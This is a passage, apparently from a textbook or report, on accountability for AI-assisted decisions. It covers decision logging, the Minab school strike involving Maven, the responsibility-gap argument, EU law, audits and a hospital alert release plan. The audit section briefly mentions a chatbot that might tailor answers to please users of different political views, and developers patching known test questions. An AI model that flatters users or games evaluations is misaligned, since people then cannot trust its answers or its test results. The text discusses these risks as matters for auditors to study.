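Suppose an insurer's language model recommends refusing to pay for an operation, a doctor who works for the insurer approves the refusal, and the patient gets worse. An investigator has to find out what happened, who caused it, who has to explain it, and who should pay or be punished. These may be different parties. A clerk may have caused the refusal by entering the wrong diagnosis code, while the insurer has to explain it and pay compensation, and nobody deserves punishment.

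Opacity and unrepeatable outputs make all four answers harder to give. If the insurer didn't store the recommendation, nobody can tell what the doctor saw, because running the model again may produce a different one. The cause is hard to establish because nobody can tell from the model's weights whether the wrong code mattered, and a single run with the corrected code may differ by chance. The doctor can explain that she followed the recommendation but not what it was based on. If the patient sues, the supplier can run the claim again, get "pay", and argue that its product works.

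### What to store

A good decision record removes some of these obstacles.

| Field | What to store | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input as received | The exact text, readings or images, including instructions and retrieved documents | Staff may correct the file later, which hides the original error |
| Data sources and their dates | Where each fact came from and when someone last checked it | A ten-year-old fact looks the same as one confirmed yesterday |
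| Versions | The model, the prompt, the surrounding software and the threshold | Investigators may examine a newer version that no longer has the fault |
| Settings | Temperature, seed, number format and tool replies | A different result on a second run has too many possible causes |
| Raw output | The score or full text, before other software rounds or shortens it | A display fault looks like a model fault |
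| What the reviewer saw | The screen, including warnings and anything behind a link | The reviewer may take the blame for ignoring something that never appeared |
| What the reviewer did, and when | Documents opened, changes, reasons and the decision, with times | A quick signature looks like a careful review |

The organisation also needs records of cases where the system did nothing. If a hospital logs only the alerts, the log will omit any patient the software missed.

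People who fear blame have a motive to alter records. The organisation can make changes detectable by calculating a short code, called a hash, from each day's records and depositing it with an outsider. If someone later changes the records, a hash recalculated from them will not match the deposited one.

### Replaying a decision and reconstructing it

An investigator can replay a decision by running the same version of the system on the stored input and comparing the outputs. The investigator can also reconstruct the decision, using the record to establish what the system produced and what people did at the time. A hospital can reconstruct a decision after its supplier has withdrawn the model, but can't replay it.

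Reconstructing a decision is a better way to establish what happened than replaying it. Suppose the insurer recorded "refuse", and the model refuses this claim in 30% of runs. Ten replays would all give "pay" about 3% of the time, so that result would not prove the record false. If 100 replays all gave "pay", the 3/n rule would put the chance of a refusal at no more than about 3%, and the investigator should suspect that the record is incomplete, perhaps missing a retrieved document.

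Replaying is more useful for finding causes, because the investigator can change one input and keep the rest. Suppose the model refuses the claim in 60 of 100 runs with the wrong diagnosis code and in 20 of 100 with the right one. At most 20 of the 60 refusals would have happened anyway, so the wrong code caused at least 40 of them, or two-thirds, apart from sampling error. An investigator can therefore still identify a cause when outputs are random, but only with a probability. In many civil courts a claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not, so two-thirds could be enough.

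### Privacy, secrecy and cost

A complete record of a medical decision duplicates much of the patient's file, and the second copy could also be stolen. EU data protection law also requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it. A hospital can reduce the duplication if the record links to the exact version of each entry in the patient's file, provided that later corrections don't overwrite that version.

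Suppliers may refuse to reveal hidden instructions or model weights, and armed forces won't publish intelligence sources. Both can still keep a sealed record and open it to a judge or an inspector with the right clearance. Someone outside the organisation can then establish what happened, although the injured person may have to accept that outsider's word.

Text records are cheap to store. An insurer that makes two million decisions a year and stores 200 kilobytes for each needs 400 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Ten hours of modest-quality drone video for each of 1,000 targets would take about 22 terabytes, which an army can also afford. Adapting old software to record what reviewers see and paying people to examine the records cost more than storage.

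### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The fullest published account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its description of the causes comes mainly from anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The New Indian Express attributes the same findings to Bloomberg, so the two accounts don't confirm each other.

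The school stood on land that had belonged to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the two by about 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. But the US military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Guard facility. One analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database.

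According to the officials, the outdated entry went into Maven with other possible targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. The order for an overwhelming opening attack left little time for checks. Maven did in minutes some of the target-list preparation that had taken staff hours in earlier wars. The proposed target then passed through the kill chain, which normally includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage.

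Reviewers who rely on the same database tend to miss the same error, as do models trained on the same records. If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing an outdated entry, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time. But if none of them looks at a recent image, five may do hardly better than one. The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists might have provided an independent check, but none of them reviewed the site. The Los Angeles Times reports that the reasons included staff cuts and a decision to leave the specialists out of planning. Their review was routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have exposed the error.

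Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials, who could not explain why. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to reject a target. This suggests such a check was technically possible, but it doesn't show that the company had promised one.

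The published evidence therefore doesn't establish that AI chose the school independently. According to Military Times, former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame because they had supplied old data. That view is compatible with overreliance on Maven, since staff who trusted it to find outdated entries had less reason to look for them.

A decision record that dated each source might have helped before the strike. For example, a rule could have blocked any target whose use nobody had confirmed within the past year. But a record of only what reached Maven would not have contained the 2019 observation, so investigators also have to search systems that never fed into the decision. Replaying the recommendation would have helped little, because the entry itself was wrong.

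### What remains disputed or unpublished

The number of deaths is uncertain. Stewart and Ali report in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva initially said 150 students had died. Amnesty International puts the toll at 156, including more than 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and Human Rights Watch cites at least 175, a figure Iranian authorities gave the New York Times. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, the journalist Banafsheh Zand objects that all such figures come from the Iranian regime. Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets, which is independent evidence of deaths but doesn't confirm a total.

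The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, although its own investigators thought US forces had probably carried it out, according to Reuters and other outlets. In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that US forces had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports the mission's conclusion that the missile was aimed at the school building and had not strayed from the compound next door. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

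The Times of Israel's *UN mission* explains that the investigators used interviews, satellite images, photographs and videos. Their standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's, and their findings are not binding. The United States did not answer their requests for information, according to Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex*.

The mission's finding on intent is the most open to challenge. It concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, which it considered worse than negligence. The unnamed officials describe reviewers who were confident that the target was military. Both could be true if senior planners knew that old entries were often wrong and ordered the attack without time to check them, but showing this would require evidence of what those planners knew. Rona (2026)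 argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

The Pentagon's report could supply that evidence, but it was still unpublished in October 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times it had been almost complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites unnamed sources who said advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the elections. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would compel the report's release, and the House version would require its release to a committee within 30 days of completion.

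### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers, including Andreas Matthias in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argue that even a full investigation of a learning machine may find nobody who deserves blame. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned from data or experience, so its maker and operator may both lack enough control to deserve blame for a particular act, and the machine can't deserve blame either.

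Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the buyer that it could choose wrong targets, and they can't control what it learns. The commander's orders don't determine its choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths.

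The most common view is that commanders are responsible for deciding to use a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, told a CSIS panel that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", according to Military Times. This view works well when a commander ignores poor test results or sets an impossible pace. It is less convincing when the weapon passed good tests and the commander took every reasonable precaution, because the blame would then fall on someone who did nothing wrong. The law of command responsibility doesn't settle the matter, because it covers superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and software can't commit a crime.

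Professional duties can establish who answers for more of these errors. A doctor owes patients reasonable care whatever tools she uses, and an engineer has a duty to test a product and report its known faults. If an insurer's doctor signs a denial without opening the file, the model's opacity does not excuse her. But a doctor who carefully follows a well-validated tool may not have breached any duty, even if the patient dies.

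Strict liability means that a company or a state has to pay for harm even if nobody was careless. Victims don't have to prove fault inside an opaque system, and the organisation that profits from the system has a reason to make it safer. However, strict liability only determines who pays. A large company may treat the payments as a business expense, and the family of someone who died may still want an explanation or a criminal trial.

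### Applying the argument to Minab

Matthias's argument fits the Minab strike poorly, if the officials' account is correct. People created the database entry, not a machine that had learned something unpredictable. Others could have corrected it, and the signs that the site was a school were visible from above. Everyone involved in targeting knows that buildings change use. The people who maintained the database, approved the target and set the timetable all had some control over the risk.

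Reviewers could rely on the database, some staff relied on Maven to check it, and Palantir considered the data the government's responsibility. If Central Command had assigned the check for outdated entries to a named officer in writing, that officer could not have assumed the software would do it. This gap in responsibility comes from how people divided the work, and they can close it without understanding the model.

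Command responsibility fits this case better, because commanders accepted the timetable and the reviews that went with it. But the officials described many small errors that added up, and punishing one commander for all of them could leave the database and its missing connection unchanged. The duty to explain what happened applies whether or not one person is to blame, so the Pentagon could publish the sequence of events, with secret sources removed, before anyone decides on punishment.

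Compensation doesn't require a guilty person either. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the UN mission called for full compensation for victims. The United States could pay the families simply because its missile hit the school, on the principle of strict liability, although no court has imposed that here.

The gap argument would be stronger if the building had never had a military use, and an opaque model had inferred from phone signals and vehicle movements that the building was a command post. There would then have been no wrong entry to correct, because the error would have arisen inside the model. Even so, investigators could ask whether the commander knew how often the model made such errors, and whether anyone had tested it on schools. If nobody had, the people who approved its use would have to answer for that. Sparrow's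 problem remains for rare errors that good tests could not have found.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include many systems that assess creditworthiness, set prices for life and health insurance, or decide who is eligible for public benefits. They also include AI in products that need an independent safety assessment before sale, such as many medical devices. Software that detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit-scoring category. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so its logging rules would not apply to a European army's targeting platform.

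The logging duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027 respectively, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. Organisations that wait until then to start recording decisions will have no comparable records of earlier errors.

The Act is also less detailed than the table above. It requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists what they must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. The Act has no such list for credit scoring, so a bank's logs could comply without showing what a loan officer saw. Suppliers and users must keep the logs under their control for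 a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws set a different period.

### The right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It also entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

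In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A bank's decision records could help show whether it does. It would be hard to argue that staff decide independently if they depart from the score in only two of 1,000 cases, but the bank would have a better case if they depart from it in 300.

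In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result could be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

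This standard is practical for a fixed score, since the company can tell a customer that she would have been accepted with one fewer unpaid bill. It is harder to meet with a model whose answer varies between runs. If the model accepts her in 40% of runs with the bill and 80% without it, the accurate explanation is that removing the bill would have doubled her chance of acceptance. The company can give that explanation only if it has run the model repeatedly both with and without the bill.

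The AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions, it can apply even if a human made the final decision. Its value before December 2027 is uncertain because it depends on the high-risk category whose rules the EU has postponed.

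### Disclosure and presumed defects

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, explicitly including software. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after that date, so most systems already in use remain under the 1985 directive.

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal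 use.

Another presumption is meant for complex products such as AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. If a patient died of sepsis after an AI alert failed to go off, her family could rely on evidence that the system had missed similar patients, without having to explain how its neural network worked. The manufacturer could rebut the presumption with tests showing that this version worked properly.

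The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination on its own, so someone wrongly refused a loan or accused of fraud by software needs another legal route. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

Claimants generally have three years to sue after they learn of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, but the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months. A manufacturer could therefore lawfully delete its logs before it is sued and have none to disclose. The presumption that applies when a manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence may not help the claimant, because it concerns evidence the manufacturer still has. The manufacturer would also have lost records that might have shown its system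 was not at fault.

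## Auditing a system before deployment and deciding whether to release it

An audit before deployment collects test results, records, and checks on reviewers, and passes them to the person who decides whether the system may be used. How far that person can rely on the audit depends on who carried it out and how much of the system the auditor could see.

### Who audits, and what they can see

A developer's own auditors can read the code, the training data and the notes on abandoned versions, and can have faults repaired before they harm anyone. But they work for the company that wants to sell the product. A buyer such as a hospital knows its own patients and staff, but it usually can't change the model. Independent auditors tend to get the least access to the system. They should also have the least to gain from a good result, unless the developer pays their fee and can choose a different firm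 next year.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out which tests each level of access allows. Applied to a hospital alert, their levels look like this:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | The output for any case the auditor submits | Measure error rates, repeat runs, alter cases |
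| Some internal signals ("grey-box") | For example, the probabilities behind an output | Find near-ties without many repeated runs |
| The model itself ("white-box") | Weights, internal calculations and the freedom to retrain | Search systematically for inputs that cause failures |
| Documents and data ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, design decisions, internal test results | Find a wrong target, missing groups or leaked information |

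Auditors can find some faults quickly by reading a system's documents. One line in a design document would have shown that the care-management software Obermeyer's team studied predicted spending instead of illness.

An auditor with access to the model itself can calculate how a small change to each input would change the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. An auditor who can only query the model has to guess which inputs to try. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might answer conservative and liberal users differently to please them. An auditor trying to rule this out with queries can only collect examples in which the chatbot doesn't do it. With access to the model's internal signals, the auditor can train a small program to distinguish the two kinds of user using only those signals. If the program fails, the chatbot is unlikely to treat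 them differently. This is stronger evidence than a set of examples, though the program may have been too weak to find the difference. If the program succeeds, the auditor still has to find out whether the chatbot uses the information.

Others think queries can tell an auditor much of what they need to know. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit, and that it shows how the system would behave in practice at less risk than deeper access. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) holds that a hospital can get most of the benefit of direct access by running new cases through the system. Relying on queries is reasonable for an alert with 20 numerical inputs, where the main question is how often it fails on local patients. It's less convincing for a language model, because nobody can list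 all the inputs it might receive, and a developer who knows the test questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

Developers have reasons to limit auditors' access, since a leak could give trade secrets to competitors or a dangerous model to people who would misuse it. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They add that developers may also fear that an audit would reveal poor performance, which is a reason to have one.

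The risk of leaks is manageable. Auditors can run their analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities on similar terms. But Casper and colleagues accept that building a flexible, thorough and secure remote interface is still a research problem, because some combinations of internal values would let an outsider reconstruct the weights.

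### An internal audit in five stages

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) describes an audit that a company's own staff carry out before launch. Most of its authors worked at Google.

In the first stage, scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm. The product team supplies the product's requirements and the company's ethical principles, and the auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. In the next stage, mapping, the auditors record who built each part, interview the engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each.

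Next the auditors collect documents, including a datasheet, which describes how the team gathered its data, and a model card, which gives the model's intended use and its performance for different groups. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the engineers write it. In the testing stage they try to provoke the failures listed in the failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), then chart each risk by likelihood and severity. Finally, they compare the results with the company's principles, agree on repairs with the engineers, and write a summary report. All the documents go into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, so that someone can later reconstruct the important decisions.

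Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two invented products. One is a photo booth that takes the picture when it detects a smile. In the mapping stage, the auditors find that this seemingly harmless product would exclude people who express themselves differently, including some autistic people. The datasheet shows that about 78% of people in the training photographs were 45 or younger. The auditors recommend more varied training data and a smile detector that stays off until the customer agrees to it. The other product screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a child could die if a case is missed, so the company might delay or cancel the product.

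The cases are invented, so they show how an audit could end in a refusal, but not how often real audits do. The procedure also measures a product against the company's own principles, so a company with vague principles can pass easily. Raji and colleagues do not specify how similar error rates must be across groups. They acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and regard internal audits as part of a wider system of checks.

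### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues adapted these stages for hospitals. They divide the work between the developer, who can change the model, and the user, who can change how staff work with it. Their example is a real audit of software that detects hip fractures on X-rays.

| Stage | Documents | In the hip fracture audit |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Statements of intended use and intended impact | Find fractures, so that patients reach surgery sooner and have fewer unnecessary scans |
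| Mapping | FMEA of the software and the clinical steps around it, with a ranking of risks | Each risk scored from 1 to 4 for severity and for frequency |
| Collecting documents | Checklist, data or datasheets, data flow diagram, model summary, earlier evaluations | Test data, the model, heatmaps and design documents |
| Testing | Analysis of errors, results for subgroups, results for altered inputs | A high error rate found in patients with abnormal bones |
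| Reflection | Summary report, repairs, date of the next audit | Closer monitoring, and possibly a narrower intended use |

The auditor made the main finding by examining the errors one by one. Many involved abnormal bones, for example in patients with Paget's disease, which deforms the skeleton. The auditor then had all such cases labelled and found an error rate of 50% among them, compared with 2.5% overall. If one patient in 100 had abnormal bones, these patients would add only half a percentage point to the overall error rate, so the problem would be hard to notice in an ordinary test result.

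The hospital could choose not to use the software for such patients, but only if staff can recognise them before it analyses the X-ray. Liu and colleagues warn that excluding patients in this way may leave some groups with worse care.

Another of their examples is software that detects a collapsed lung. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who did not. A chest drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the software did best on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

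Searching through many subgroups will also produce false positives. If an auditor tests 20 independent groups at the usual 5% significance level and the software treats them all equally, the chance of finding at least one apparent difference is 64%. Liu and colleagues therefore consider such findings provisional until they are confirmed in a larger sample. They also warn against using the risk scores as a measure of safety, since the scores only rank problems by priority.

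### European assessment before sale

The EU's AI Act requires the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name (the provider) to assess the system before it goes on the market. For most uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, the provider does this alone. It checks its quality management, technical documentation and design against the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration of conformity. Public bodies, lenders and insurers that use such systems must also assess how they affect people's fundamental rights before using them for the first time.

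An outside assessor, called a notified body, has to take part in two main situations: when a provider of biometric identification has not fully applied the official technical standards, and when a product already needs outside assessment under a different law. The EU's medical device rules generally require outside assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a hospital alert would need a notified body, but software that decides whether a family receives benefits would not.

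Like the logging duties, these duties have been postponed to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The medical device rules already apply. A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change in the first assessment.

Self-assessment costs little and can start early, but the party making the judgement profits from a favourable answer. A notified body is more independent, but it mostly examines the manufacturer's documents and can't tell a particular hospital how the alert will perform on its wards.

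### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use an automated tool to select job applicants or candidates for promotion to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

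For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tool is covered, so a missing report could mean that the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or has ignored the law. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

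The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department.

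The law produced some public information that would not otherwise exist, but experience with it suggests that an audit requirement needs a clear test of who is covered and a regulator that looks for violations without waiting for complaints. The content of the audit also matters, because a tool that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 and pass easily, although it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best-qualified applicants.

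### What buyers can demand in a contract

A buyer has the most influence before it signs the contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four US agencies, and several of the problems it found began with the contract. GAO chose the purchases to cover a range of uses, so they don't show how common each problem is.

The Department of Defense first funded Maven without documented requirements to get it quickly. Officials then found they could not hold suppliers to weekly deliveries, and they are adding performance requirements to later contracts. They also tried out several suppliers' products under small contracts before committing to larger ones. The disaster agency FEMA used an existing contract to buy a language model that helped draft plans for reducing disaster risks. This saved time, but the contract gave FEMA no right to demand testing after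 the purchase. In another purchase, FEMA did not obtain the data rights it needed to share the software's damage assessments with state governments.

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office says that agencies should test proposed AI systems before awarding a contract and monitor them afterwards. It says independent evaluations should use data that the supplier cannot access and that resemble the data the system will handle in use. Writing these requirements into a contract takes expertise that many buyers lack. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that they had struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier because they had too few technical experts.

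A hospital could turn these lessons into contract terms:

| Term | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|
| A test on the hospital's own hidden cases before full payment | The supplier chooses the test or prepares for it |
| Maximum error rates, with a right to end the contract | Poor performance has no consequence |
| Notice of every update, and time to run both versions side by side | The supplier replaces the tested version |
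| The target variable, a datasheet and a list of known failures | The hospital has to discover basic facts by experiment |
| Ownership of logs and outputs, and the right to show them to an auditor | The hospital can't investigate an error |
| The right to publish test results | Other hospitals repeat the same mistake |

A small hospital may be unable to get all of these from a large supplier, so it could negotiate jointly with others. Buyers also need to make sharing results routine. FEMA staff noticed that the damage software confused different types of dwelling and told the supplier, but they did not document the problem for colleagues elsewhere who might use the same contract. GAO found that none of the four agencies required its staff to record such lessons, and all four agreed to change this.

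### Whether another auditor would get the same result

Language models now do some auditing, because people can't read millions of outputs. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) tested four models as auditors of two invented personnel applications, one of which wrote performance reviews. The models checked 320 texts against yes-or-no rules up to 90 times at temperature 0. Their verdicts agreed in more than 99% of runs, but the reasons they gave often differed. For a rule limiting reviews to 200 words, the most common word count the models gave for a text appeared in only 19% of the runs on average.

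A model that counts 185 words in one run and 192 in the next will pass the text both times. The verdict may be right, but the written reason is worthless as evidence, and a text close to the word limit could get either verdict. Reasons were much more consistent when the model could quote specific text, such as the project examples a review had to include. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything a program can count or match exactly, and keeping language models for questions such as tone. The study measured only consistency, so even a 99% agreement rate doesn't show that the verdicts were correct.

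In the document study by Suzuki, described earlier, a model had to judge whether a manufacturer had tested enough blood glucose meters. In one run it quoted one experiment from the file and answered "satisfied". In another it quoted different experiments from the same file and answered "not satisfied". In the other three runs it could not determine the answer. An auditor who had run it only once might have recorded either "satisfied" or "not satisfied" as a definite finding.

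Suzuki's own system keeps every step fixed, from reading the scanned pages to checking the quotations. It made 776 assessments from 337 public documents and stored a hash of the output at each step. Reruns gave identical results after interruptions, in a different order, on another day and on another machine with the same type of chip. On a different type of chip, 34 of the 776 verdicts changed. Two machines with that second type of chip gave identical results, so the changes came from the type of chip, not random variation.

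If a system's verdicts are exactly repeatable, an auditor who replaces one document and reruns the audit knows that the new document caused every changed verdict. If the verdicts vary between runs, the auditor would need many repetitions to tell which changes the document caused. But the 34 changes show that even an exactly repeatable verdict can depend on something as irrelevant as the type of chip. Nobody outside Suzuki's company has reproduced the results yet.

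Human auditors' findings also vary. Liu and colleagues note that failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) can be hard to reproduce and may be incomplete. An organisation can check how closely auditors agree by giving a second auditor 50 of the same cases without the first auditor's findings. To make this possible, the audit file has to contain the cases, the code, the versions, any prompts and the rules for counting an error.

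### A release decision for the hospital alert

The invented hospital now has to decide on version 3.2 of its ward alert, starting from the claim it wrote before testing.

The hospital has run the alert on a year of records from its eight adult medical wards, covering 8,000 patients, of whom 400 became seriously ill. It has also run a ten-week silent trial on 1,500 patients, of whom 75 became ill. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

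| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags at least 80% of ill patients by day | 340 of 400 in the records, at all hours (81–88%); 39 of 45 by day in the silent trial (73–95%) | Few live cases | Release |
| Flags at least 80% at night | 15 of 30 in the silent trial (31–69%); laboratory results arrived up to three hours late | Whether faster results would solve the problem | Further testing |
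| At most 100 false alarms per 1,000 patients | 88 in the records, 92 in the silent trial | Whether nurses will start to ignore them | Release, with weekly counts |
| Misses fewer patients than the paper score | 60 missed, against 100 for the paper score with as many false alarms | Nurses also notice signs that neither score includes | Release alongside the paper score |
| Works for dialysis patients | 12 of 24 ill patients flagged in the records (29–71%) | The cause | Exclude them for now |
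| Gives the same decision on the same readings | No flips in 300 cases run ten times each | Other servers may differ | Release on the tested server |
| Leads to earlier treatment | None | Whether staff respond in time | Limited release, as a trial |
| Works for children | None | Everything | Reject this use |

The alert looked equally good at all hours in the records because they included the late laboratory results. Only the silent trial showed the problem at night. Amsterdam's live pilot similarly contradicted its earlier tests.

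The evidence supports a limited release. For six months, the alert will run during the day on all eight wards, but staff will see it on only four, which the hospital will choose at random. It will not cover dialysis patients, and nurses will keep using the paper score for everyone. The hospital will compare how soon doctors examine patients who get worse in each group of wards. Eight wards are far too few to show an effect on deaths.

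A full release would put the alert in use at night, when it missed half of the ill patients and a nurse might skip a check because it had not gone off. Waiting for more tests would also leave some patients without an early warning. In the records, the alert caught 40 more ill patients in a year than the paper score did. If 60% of that gain comes by day, matching the share of patients who got worse by day in the silent trial, waiting six months would lose about 12 daytime warnings across the eight wards. The limited release secures about half of them. The hospital would have rejected the alert if it had done no better than the paper score by day.

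The hospital should also decide in advance when to switch the alert off. Liu and colleagues recommend a "hard stop", a minimum performance level below which staff withdraw the device immediately. The hospital could review the alert after every 50 ill patients and withdraw it if it has flagged fewer than 33 of them. If the true sensitivity is still 80%, the chance of withdrawing the alert by mistake at any one review is less than 1%. If the sensitivity has fallen to 60%, the hospital would withdraw the alert at the first review about three times in four, and if it has fallen to 50%, almost always.

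With about 240 ill patients a year during the day, these reviews would happen only every 11 weeks. The hospital therefore also needs faster signals, such as the number of alerts per shift and the share of patients with missing laboratory results. It should stop the alert at once in some cases, for example if one patient's score appears on another patient's chart. Withdrawal is easy here because nurses never stopped using the paper score. A hospital that had abandoned its old method would have to weigh the harm of a sudden withdrawal against the harm of continuing.

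How much the hospital has to retest after an update depends on what has changed:

| Change | Test before use |
|---|---|
| Appearance of the alert on the screen | Rerun the stored cases and check what nurses see |
| New server, chip or supporting software | Rerun the stored cases and examine every changed decision |
| New threshold or retrained model | Repeat the test on past records and the silent trial |
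| New kind of patient or new purpose | Write a new claim and start the audit again |

A retrained model needs the local tests even if a regulator has already approved the change under a change control plan, because that approval doesn't cover the hospital's own patients or laboratory. The permission for version 3.2 should also expire after six months unless the people who granted it renew it. If they haven't looked at the results by then, the alert is switched off.
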